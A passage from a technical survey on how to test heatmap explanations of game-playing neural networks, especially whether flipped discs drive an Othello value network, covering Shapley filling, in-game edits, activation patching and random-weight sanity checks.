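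The conditional score is more useful for detecting discrimination, because the second network can still treat men and women differently through other inputs. For the claim about flipped discs, though, the zero is correct. Frye and colleagues also show that for a perfect predictor, conditional scores depend only on how well the inputs predict the outcome. A flipped disc could then score highly just because it indicates who is winning.

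Their argument about unfamiliar inputs is more troubling. They generated 10,000 artificial data points, each with 20 numbers. In 99% of the points, all 20 numbers were noisy copies of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five numbers were noisy copies of the opposite value. A program learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so the correct explanation of each one was its first five numbers. Independent filling failed to rank those five highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling made far fewer errors. Independent filling mixes numbers from different points, which creates new mismatches that the detector also flags as outliers. A value network might react similarly to a board that mixes discs from different games.

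Even so, conditional filling is a poor tool for testing flips. Sarpong and Commey note that it requires estimating a high-dimensional distribution, which is intractable except in special cases. Sundararajan and Najmi found it highly sensitive to sparse data. In the middle of an Othello game, a few revealed squares may match only one recorded position. The method then fills all the other squares from that position and gives the first few squares almost all the credit.

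A more basic problem is that a method restricted to legal positions cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together under the rules. After Black opens with f5, for example, e5 must hold a black disc given the other 63 squares. If we remove only e5 and fill it conditionally, we get the same black disc back, and the measured effect is zero regardless of how the network uses e5.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which accounts for how the features cause one another. Since the placed disc causes the flips, it would get much of the credit for their effects. This suits a player choosing a move, but it would hide the contribution of the flipped discs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) accepts both independent and conditional filling for practical use. It says that independent filling describes the model's functional form,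 whereas conditional filling spreads credit between correlated features and can reveal hidden dependencies. Independent filling therefore better suits a claim about what drives a value output, provided one checks how the network behaves on the mixed boards.

### Training on partly hidden boards

Another solution is to train agents on incomplete boards so that these boards become familiar. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) did this for Connect Four, in which players drop coloured pieces into columns and try to get four in a row, in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*. The input had one grid for each player's pieces and a third for the open squares. Each turn, the program hid the colours of a random share of the pieces by setting their entries in the two colour grids to zero. The third grid still showed which squares were occupied, so the agent could always find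 a legal move.

One agent trained with full information, one with up to half of the colours hidden and one with up to all of them hidden. The table shows how they performed with every colour visible. The opponent in the middle column was a search program that could simulate 1,000 games. The last column shows how many of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game each agent got right.

| Colours hidden in training | Win rate against the search program | Correct moves |
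|---|---|---|
| none | 0.936 | 39 |
| up to half | 0.660 | 39 |
| up to all | 0.469 | 29 |

To test Shapley values, the researchers took 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The right answer was the three pieces that the move completed into a line. When the calculation hid at most half of the colours, the three highest-scoring pieces included at least two of the right ones in at least 75% of positions. The results were worse when it hid up to all of them, even for the agent trained that way. That agent's choice of move had become essentially random in many positions with more than half of the colours hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the best move is poorly defined when so little is visible, and that the training did too little to make the agent express its uncertainty.

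They also held a tournament between heatmap methods. Each method chose half of the colours to reveal, and the agent played seeing only those. DeepShap, a relative of DeepLIFT, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, were among the best. SmoothGrad did worst, although it had beaten the plain gradient in Mandai and Kaneko's test of a Go value output. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tournament used the agent's move probabilities instead of a value output.

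Wäldchen and colleagues limited their approach to games in which the occupied squares determine the legal moves. In Othello, legal moves also depend on the discs' colours, but this matters less for a value network because the program can find the legal moves on the full board and hide colours only from the network. The target is also well defined, because if the network is trained to minimise squared error, the best output for a partly hidden board is the average result of the games that fit the visible discs.

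However, that average amounts to conditional filling that the network has learned rather than calculated. If g7 always matches h8, showing either disc would give the network the same information, so both would get credit. The scores would also describe the network trained with hidden colours, not an ordinary value network.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, avoid impossible inputs by making edits inside the game. They studied agents that learned to play Atari games from the screen. Heatmap methods usually blur or mask part of the screen, producing a picture the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead used versions of the games with adjustable settings. They moved an object or changed a number, and let the game draw the new screen.

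They first examined how other researchers had used heatmaps for such agents. In 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed, they found a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on heatmaps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of those three, the evidence was more heatmaps from additional games.

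Their first experiment used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It tested a popular explanation of the agents' play, that they learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The heatmap was bright around a tunnel, and if the explanation were right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead it faded when the researchers moved the bricks left and became stronger when they moved them right. Reflecting the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve the pattern either. This is good evidence against a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but the agent might still have aimed at the tunnel in its original position.

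The second experiment used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright in the heatmap as the player's own figure. The researchers reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes altered how many points the agent earned, often because it died early, so its play depended on the display. But the score's brightness hardly changed, and the correlations between the change in points and the change in brightness were only 0.041 to 0.274. The heatmap correctly marked the score as important, but gave almost no indication of when a false score would hurt the agent.

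In the third experiment, enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues measured 1,000 frames and concluded that distance and brightness were unrelated. This conclusion is too strong, because one of the five enemies had a correlation of −0.275, which was in the expected direction and very unlikely to arise by chance. When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was only −0.028. Something else probably varied with both distance and brightness in the recorded frames, and only the intervention could reveal this.

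Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. They tested only one type of agent on two games, so their experiments cannot show that heatmaps always fail, but they show that a convincing explanation can fail a simple test. Editing inside the game also ensures only that the screen is drawn properly, not that it resembles the training data. A real game of Amidar never counts down from 3,000, for example, so the agent may have played badly because the display was strange.

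They also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change something relevant besides the intended target. If the aim is to test the flipped discs in Othello, choosing a different move would be a fat-hand intervention, because much else changes too.

### Which Othello edits stay within the rules

A value network for Othello receives the position itself, so any edit to its input creates a new position, and it matters whether legal play can produce that position. Emptying a square is often a poor choice, because discs never leave the board. The four central squares are occupied from the start, so a board with one of them empty is always impossible. Removing any disc also changes whether the number of empty squares is odd or even, which determines who makes the last move if nobody passes. The effect of removing a disc can show that the network's output depends on having a disc there, but not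 that it depends on the disc's colour. For g7 in the b2 example, emptying the square and changing the disc's colour had opposite effects.

Turning a disc back to its old colour matches the claim about flips more closely. It keeps the same squares occupied and the same player to move. The resulting board may still be unreachable. One easy check is that whoever moved last must have at least three discs in an unbroken line: the placed disc, a flipped disc and the anchor. If the edit leaves no such line, the board is impossible, but a remaining line doesn't prove that the board is reachable. On an unreachable board, a change in output still shows that the network uses the disc's colour there, but the size of the change is weak evidence about ordinary play.

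Two legal games sometimes reach boards that differ in only a few squares. Suppose one game starts f5, f4, c3, d6 and another starts f5, d6, c3, f4. Both boards then have discs on the same eight squares, with Black to move, and they differ only at d5 and e4. In the first, d5 is black and e4 is white, and in the second the colours are swapped. The difference between the network's two outputs is therefore the effect of that swap. It doesn't show which of the two discs matters, and a suitable second board doesn't always exist. For example, no legal board has e5 still white just after the opening move f5.

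Tests based on symmetry don't depend on such luck. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether Leela Chess Zero gives equal evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1, to chess positions that must have equal value. Rotating or reflecting the board has no effect on the true result if there are no pawns and no castling, and exchanging the two sides' positions has no effect in general. Playing a forced move or the best move should also leave the value unchanged for a given player.

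| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Exchange of sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

The first and last rows are not directly comparable. For rotations and reflections, Fluri and colleagues used artificial positions and recorded the largest difference among several versions of each one. For exchanges, they used positions from real games and made one comparison for each. Leela searched ahead before each evaluation, and more search made it more consistent, so a value network alone would probably fail more often.

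Othello has no pawns or castling, so all rotations and reflections preserve the true result, but some produce boards that a standard game cannot reach. The half-turn and the two diagonal reflections leave the starting position unchanged, so they turn every legal game into another legal game. The other reflections and the quarter-turns swap the colours of the starting discs. For example, reflecting the board after f5 from left to right leaves White's only disc on e4, which cannot happen after one move from the standard start. Exchanging both the colours and the turn also preserves the result. However, if a network always receives the board from the side of the player to move, this exchange doesn't change its input, so the network passes the test automatically.

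If a network gives a board and its half-turn different values, at least one of those values is wrong. The same test applies to heatmaps. If g7 is bright on one board, b2 should be equally bright after a half-turn. If it isn't, no explanation based on Othello strategy can account for both maps. Passing the test doesn't show that flipped discs drive the value, because the half-turn moves the placed, flipped and anchor discs together.

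Forced moves are more informative about flips, because a forced move flips discs but cannot change who should win. If the network's value for the mover changes anyway, a heatmap of that change explains an error. Passes help to show whether the change of turn causes some of these errors. When a player has no legal move, the turn changes and every disc stays where it is, so any change in that player's value comes from the turn alone.

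## Changing the network's internal activations

Turning a disc back on the board shows whether the value output depends on that disc, but not how the network uses it. A network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output, and researchers can edit these too. In activation patching, they copy some activations from a run on one board into a run on another and measure how the output changes.

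### Copying one location at a time

Applying this to flipped discs requires two boards. One is the actual board after a move. The other is identical, including whose turn it is, except that the flipped discs have their old colour.

1. Run the network on the actual board. Store all its activations and its value, $V_{\text{actual}}$.
2. Run it on the turned-back board and record the value, $V_{\text{back}}$.
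3. Run it on the turned-back board again, but overwrite the activations at one location, such as the numbers for e5 in the third layer, with those stored in step 1.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and record the new value, $V_{\text{patched}}$.

The share of the value difference that the copied activations restore is

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{patched}} - V_{\text{back}}}{V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{back}}} .$$

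*R* is 0 if copying that location made no difference, and 1 if copying it alone brought back the whole effect of the flips. *R* can also be negative or greater than 1, and it is useless when the flips hardly changed the value, because the denominator is then close to zero. Copying a whole layer always gives 1 if the later layers take their input only from that layer. Copying e5 at the input is the same as changing the colour of e5 on the board, so the board edits in earlier sections are a special case of patching.

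We can also copy activations in the opposite direction, from the turned-back board into the run on the actual board, and measure how much of the value disappears. The two directions can give different results. For example, the move to b5 opened the corners a8 and h8 to the mover. Evaluator A gave 0.60 if at least one corner was open, and evaluator B gave 0.60 only if both were. Suppose each evaluator has one internal unit that equals 1 when a8 is open and another that equals 1 when h8 is open. The table shows the results of copying only the a8 unit.

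| Copying the unit for a8 | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Into the turned-back board: share of the value restored | 100% | 0% |
| Into the actual board: share of the value lost | 0% | 100% |

The unit is sufficient but not necessary for evaluator A, because the other corner gives the same value, and necessary but not sufficient for evaluator B. A researcher who copied the unit's activation in only one direction would wrongly conclude that one of the evaluators does not use a8.

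Patching can help trace where in the network the flips have their effect, but it still has the problem of impossible boards. The board with the flips undone often can't be reached by legal play. Even if both boards are legal, the patched run combines activations that no single board would produce.

### Information moves to other squares

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) patched the network of Leela Chess Zero. Its policy output, which gives move probabilities, and its value output, which gives the chances of a win, draw and loss, share the same 15 layers. The network is a transformer, so each square has its own list of numbers in every layer, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. The main experiments measured the policy output, and an appendix reports the same experiments for the value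 output.

The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves and a much smaller network doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a second board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that spoiled the best move in Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the small network's output. They then copied activations from Leela's run on the changed board into its run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. A large drop in the probability of the best move meant that Leela's choice depended on the information at that location.

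In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The changed board differs from the original only at h6. Copying activations had the largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4, where the rook will land, in a middle layer, and at g6, where the knight lands first, in a late layer. Since g6 and h4 were the same on both boards, the network must have moved information about the change to those squares.

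The same pattern held on average. In layer 10, copying the square where the player's second move lands reduced the log odds of the best move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55, leaving out the changed square and the square where the first move lands. Jenner and colleagues found similar results when they instead measured the log odds of winning from the value output. They think this is because the policy and the value share almost all of their computation.

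This affects how to read Grad-CAM, which draws an inner layer over the board as if each location still represented the square beneath it. In Leela's puzzle, Grad-CAM might highlight h6 for an early layer, h4 for a middle layer and g6 for a late layer, although the position is the same. Its maps need not match the patching results exactly, because it uses gradients instead of patches. Leela's value output uses all 64 squares of the last layer, so information about a piece can also reach it through squares far from that piece.

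A highlighted e5 in an Othello network's heatmap may reflect information about other squares. To test this, a researcher can run the network on two boards that differ only at h8, then copy one layer's activations for e5 from one run into the other. If the network's value output changes, the e5 activations in that layer hold information about h8, because the disc on e5 is the same on both boards. A square that isn't highlighted can also be misleading, since the network may have moved the information about its disc elsewhere.

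Jenner and colleagues also cut individual connections. One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the square where the player's second move lands to the square where the first one lands. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than removing all of the head's other 4,095 connections together, so general damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. However, in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, removing the other connections had the larger effect.

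The sizes of these effects don't apply to ordinary positions, because the researchers selected both the puzzles and the changes to the board. They also retrained the network slightly to ignore earlier positions. The original network takes the past eight boards as input, and when they altered this history, its output sometimes changed a lot for reasons they could not identify. Anyone patching an Othello network that takes past boards as input would have to decide what the history should contain when a disc on the current board returns to its old colour.

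The claim that Leela looks ahead is disputed. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, frames the issue as whether such networks memorise or can calculate moves as human players do. Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela represents future moves along one line of play, and say they did not test whether it compares several lines. The dispute matters less for heatmaps, because the patching results show that information had moved between squares, whether or not the network uses it to look ahead.

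### The policy and the value can disagree

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) give a reason to be cautious about applying results for a network's policy to its value. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they passed activations from intermediate layers of the same Leela network through the policy's output stage, which shows what move the network would have preferred if it had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the favourite at an intermediate layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 of these, which they call "forgotten puzzles".

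Patching and cutting connections gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles and the solved ones. The information about future moves was present and still affected the probability of the correct move, but other factors outweighed it in the last layers. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

To test whether a learned preference for safety was responsible, the researchers added a fixed vector to the activations that made the policy less sensitive to the opponent's threats. At the best layer, this recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random vectors of comparable strength did much worse, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the network. But vectors for some other chess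 concepts also beat the random ones, so the evidence for safety in particular is less conclusive.

All of these tests measured the policy. When Sandmann and colleagues tested the value output on the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the policy's chosen move in 97.0% of them. A network's two outputs can therefore favour different moves, so even convincing evidence that flipped discs affect an Othello network's move probabilities would not establish that they affect its value. The value output may still have preferences similar to the policy's, because the network evaluated the later boards in separate runs, and the solution may be easier to recognise on those boards.

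In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) also studied Leela's policy and identified further attention heads involved in look-ahead. In Go, Du (2023) examined how the network Leela Zero reads ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. A single distant stone can decide whether the chase succeeds, much as a distant anchor disc can decide whether an Othello move is possible. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Du analysed intermediate layers only by measuring how far outputs diverge. Such measures can show at which depth a network's output settles, but not whether the distant stone changes the network's value.

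### Othello discs that exist only inside a network

The experiments closest to flipping discs use Othello-GPT, which receives a list of moves and predicts the next one. It has no value output, and its input never includes the board. Disc colours are represented only in the network's activations, so changing a disc's colour requires editing those activations.

*Emergent World Representations* did this with a probe, a small separate network that reads the contents of each square from the activations. To turn a white disc black, the researchers adjusted the activations *x* step by step until the probe reported a black disc there and the rest of the board as before:

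$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

where *L* is the probe's error relative to the desired board and α is the size of the step. One edit was not enough, because later layers also receive information from earlier moves, which the edit leaves alone. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

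They then compared the network's predictions before and after the edit with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that legal play cannot reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so an impossible board need not produce erratic output. But the same rules determine the legal moves on any board, and a network can learn them from every game. A value network has to judge who is winning, and may do so much less reliably on strange boards.

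To draw what it calls a latent saliency map, the paper changes the colour of one disc at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted move falls:

$$S_i = p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after changing } i} .$$

One version of Othello-GPT learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its heatmaps highlight almost exactly the squares that make the predicted move legal, namely those with the discs it would flip and the anchor disc at the end of the line. This makes sense because the legal moves in its training games were chosen without regard to quality. If a White move is legal only because it flips the disc on e5, turning that disc white makes the move illegal, and the network's probability for it should drop to almost zero.

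These discs affect the output because they affect whether the next move is legal, not how good it is. SARFA has a similar problem, because removing a disc could make the explained move illegal. A value network evaluates the board after the move has been played, so changing a flipped disc can't make that move illegal. The bright discs in these maps therefore provide no evidence about flipped discs in a value network.

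Redundancy can cause a heatmap to miss discs here too. If a move would flip discs along two lines, changing one disc to the mover's colour may prevent flips along one line but not the other. The move remains legal, so a map made by changing one disc at a time could highlight neither line.

The other version of the network learned from about 112,000 games between tournament players. Its maps highlight the squares that make a move legal, but also many others. *Emergent World Representations* attributes this to strategy, since strong moves depend on the whole board. That is probably part of the reason, but some of the complexity may be noise. The probe misread about 10% of squares in this network's middle layers, compared with 2% to 3% for the network trained on random games. This network's top prediction was also illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the other. An edit based on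 a less accurate probe is more likely to change something other than the intended disc. The paper suggests comparing its maps with ordinary saliency maps for an Othello program that takes the board as input, which would bring the method closer to value networks.

### Changing several discs at once

A move often flips several discs, so testing the whole group requires several edits at once. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, made such edits in a network of the same kind. Their probe describes each disc as a combination of two parts, a vector $r_s$ for the square and a vector $f_c$ for its contents (the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or nothing). A matrix *B*, calculated from the activations, records which contents go with which square. The probe's score for contents *c* on square *s* is

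$$r_s^{\top} B f_c .$$

To change a disc from colour *c* to colour *d*, one adds $r_s (f_d - f_c)^{\top}$ to *B* and translates this change back into activations. To change several discs, one adds one such term for each disc.

On 1,000 test positions, the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the edited boards almost perfectly, for both single and combined edits. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried ten strengths between 0.25 and 2.5 for each edit, separately for every test position. Editing three discs therefore allowed 1,000 combinations of strengths. The low error rate shows that a suitable combination usually exists, but not that someone could choose it in advance. Edits based on simpler probes, with a separate direction for each square and colour, also had almost no errors, so the results don't favour the new description over the old one.

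Lee and colleagues checked that the edited boards had no disconnected groups of discs. Legal play always keeps the discs connected, but a connected board can still be unreachable. They measured only move predictions, and this network has no value output either. Their method of adding edits together could still be useful for a value network if a probe could read the board from its middle layers. Researchers could then turn back a whole group of flipped discs in those layers and check whether the value changes as much as it does when the same discs are changed on the input board.

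### Removing a feature from a value network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explained a network's value output, then tested the explanation by editing the network. Their agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and circular saws. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value output estimates the chance of completing the level, with a small discount for delay.

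The researchers applied integrated gradients to the third of the network's five convolutional layers instead of to the screen, with a layer of zeros as the baseline. They grouped the activations into features, each corresponding to a direction *v* in the layer. Some features responded to saws, coins or enemies moving left. The resulting heatmap shows where on the screen each feature raises or lowers the value.

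Such a map can highlight an object that isn't there. In one frame, the value dropped from 94% to 85% because the network wrongly detected a saw where the agent was crouching in front of a mottled background. The map correctly marked the agent as the cause of the drop, which nobody could have worked out from the screen alone.

To test the explanation, Hilton and colleagues removed one feature at a time. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the part of the activations *h* that points in the direction *v*:

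$$h' = h - \frac{v^{\top}h}{v^{\top}v}\, v .$$

They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels it failed, by cause.

| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

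Failures rose mainly where the explanation predicted, which is good evidence that the researchers identified the features correctly. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased failures caused by right-moving enemies eightfold, though the researchers note that enemies can change direction.

When the researchers made the saws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature caused only about two fifths as many failures, so the network must have had other ways to detect saws. Similarly, removing one internal feature for flipped discs might barely change an Othello network's value, even if the network used flipped discs through another route.

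The features came from an explanation of the value output, but the test measured the agent's play. The value and the policy share the edited layer, so the extra failures could have come from a change in the policy alone. Comparing the value outputs of the original and edited networks on the same frames, with and without saws, would test the value directly and take less computation than playing 10,000 levels.

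Hilton and colleagues also found features with unexpected signs, and suggest that correlations between objects may explain them. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, a network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both networks would give the same value on ordinary levels. An Othello network could likewise give the placed disc more credit than the whole move deserves and subtract the excess for the flipped discs. A negative score for the flipped discs could then describe the network correctly but mislead a player who used it to choose moves.

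Clear features may also be harder to find in a network trained on a narrow range of games. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, they judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable, depending on the agent and the person judging. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. They describe these ratings as subjective and mainly illustrative, but the result suggests caution with an Othello network trained on only a few openings.

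### Why one kind of edit is weak evidence

An internal edit can change the output because it removes relevant information, or because it gives the rest of the network numbers unlike anything it received in training. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a preprint about a language model that plays chess, shows how easy it is to confuse the two. For part of its reasoning, the model feeds its own internal vectors back in at four input positions instead of writing words. Using 100 boards, Kshirsagar compared an unedited baseline with five edits to those input positions. The table shows how often the model chose a legal move in each condition, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning.

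| Contents of the four positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors (baseline) | 48% | 58% |
| The same average vector every time | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of normal size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding, to keep the original length | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model plays just as many legal moves with an average vector, which contains no information about the current board. Its collapse with zeros is better explained by the strangeness of the input, since it had never received a vector of zeros. Testing only zeros would therefore have made the model seem to depend heavily on these vectors. In a larger test with 1,000 boards, run only on the model after reinforcement learning, removing the positions or padding them did cause a small but statistically significant loss. The average vector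 and the random vectors still had no detectable effect.

The study is limited because it uses one training run for each version of the model and compares the edits by counting legal moves and false claims of checkmate, not by measuring changes in a value output or in the quality of play. Using several edits also doesn't guarantee agreement about what they mean. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a similar system for mathematics, in which zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the silent steps reduced it by 19 percentage points, and random vectors reduced it by 9.5. The order of severity is much the same as in the chess model, but the study of Switch concluded that the silent steps did contribute to the system's performance. Both conclusions could be right for their own systems, since random vectors did measurable harm in Switch and none in the chess model.

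In an Othello value network, the effect of setting the activations at a flipped square to zero would be especially hard to interpret. This could remove information about the disc and about other squares that the network has moved there, and at the same time give the next layer an unusual input. Copying activations from the board with the flipped discs turned back is better because those activations come from a real run and differ only as a result of the flips.

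A second patch can help identify what the copied activations contain. The researcher takes a board from another game that has the same discs on the flipped squares but different discs elsewhere, and copies its activations for the flipped squares into the run on the actual board. If this barely changes the value while activations from the turned-back board lower it, the value depends on the colours of the flipped discs at that point in the network. If both patches lower the value, the activations probably also carry information about the rest of the board, and the researcher should repeat the comparison in an earlier layer.

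## Networks for which the right answer is known

Suppose a heatmap of an Othello value network highlights the flipped discs, but turning them back barely changes the output. The heatmap may be wrong, or the unfamiliar board may have made the network's output unreliable. We can't easily tell which, because we don't know in advance what the network relies on. It therefore makes sense to test the heatmap method first on a network whose workings we know, since any error in the map must then come from the method. The hand-made evaluators for the moves b2 and b5 served this purpose on paper, but trained networks are a harder test because their calculations are less tidy.

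### Random weights and random labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing about its task, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

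Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. This method computes the gradient backwards through the network but discards negative values at every ReLU (a unit that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

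For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. In the heatmap for a photograph of a bird, its outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, and the absolute scores kept much of their ranking. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone who looks only at brightness could therefore mistake an untrained network's map for a trained one's.

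Adebayo and colleagues explain part of this with a very small network. It applies one 3 × 3 filter *w* at every position of the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. Away from the border of the image, the slope at pixel (*i*, *j*) is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl} ,$$

where *a* is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In a uniform area the units are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same slope. At an edge the pattern of active units is different, so the edge can stand out even if the filter is random. The map then works as an edge detector. On an Othello board, the edges are the borders between black discs, white discs and empty squares. A move shifts these borders around the discs it flips, so even an untrained network's map may change there.

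Randomising the weights is a quick first check for a flipped-square heatmap, but a pre-move baseline can make the trained and random networks' maps look alike because both give unchanged squares a score of zero. Suppose a move flips five discs, so that six squares have non-zero scores and the other 58 are zero in both maps. Even if the two networks rank the six squares in unrelated orders, the rank correlation of their absolute scores over the whole board averages about 0.997. The comparison should cover only the changed squares and keep the signs of the scores.

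### Objections to the random-weight test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the random-weight test cannot rank heatmap methods. They covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and measured how well each method's scores matched the effect on the classifier. Guided backpropagation did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three in the random-weight test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules, also did much better than those three.

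One reason they give is the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2} .$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. This counts as a large change in the test, so the method gets an excellent score even though its maps contain no information.

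The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers are, so a faithful map must give that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were still correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. These are good reasons not to require a completely different map at every stage. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, because its maps stayed the same even after all the layers had been randomised.

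Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network's map may highlight the right object. They therefore added a rectangle or an empty circle to some pictures, left the others unchanged, and trained two networks on the full set. One network had to identify the added shape, if any, and the other the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from those of a random network.

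The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that such checks may be too weak to choose between methods, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the revised version. But their design is better than a comparison with random weights, because both networks receive the same pictures, only the labels differ, and the experimenter knows which object each map should highlight.

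### The same check on game-playing agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber and colleagues, 2022) ran the random-weight test on agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 screens from each. It compared five methods that change parts of the screen and measure the effect, including occlusion, LIME and SARFA. Most depended on the learned weights about as much as the best methods in earlier studies of image classifiers, with two exceptions. LIME's maps stayed very similar on one of the three similarity measures, which compares edges, but probably only because LIME divides a given screen into the same patches every time. The method of Greydanus and colleagues, which blurs a small circle, had a more serious problem, because its maps changed little when the output layer was made random.

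The cause was the scoring formula, which adds up the squared changes in all of an agent's outputs, one for each action. When Huber and colleagues scored only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. A value network with a single output should not have this problem, because ranking board squares by the squared change in one number gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute change. The problem could arise in a network with separate outputs for win, draw and loss.

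The researchers also started from a fully disturbed screen, restored the highest-scoring pixels first and tracked how quickly the agent's output recovered. Occlusion gave the best results for the estimated value of the situation, and SARFA for the advantage of the chosen action over the others. In Pac-Man, most methods often highlighted the displayed score, which is a good guide to how well the game is going but not to the next move. SARFA did not highlight it in any of the maps they inspected. Occlusion is therefore the more natural choice for a claim about a value output. The results also depended on the type of disturbance. Maps made with black patches did best when the test used black pixels, but did about as badly as random maps when it used random pixels.

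### Removing the highlighted inputs and retraining

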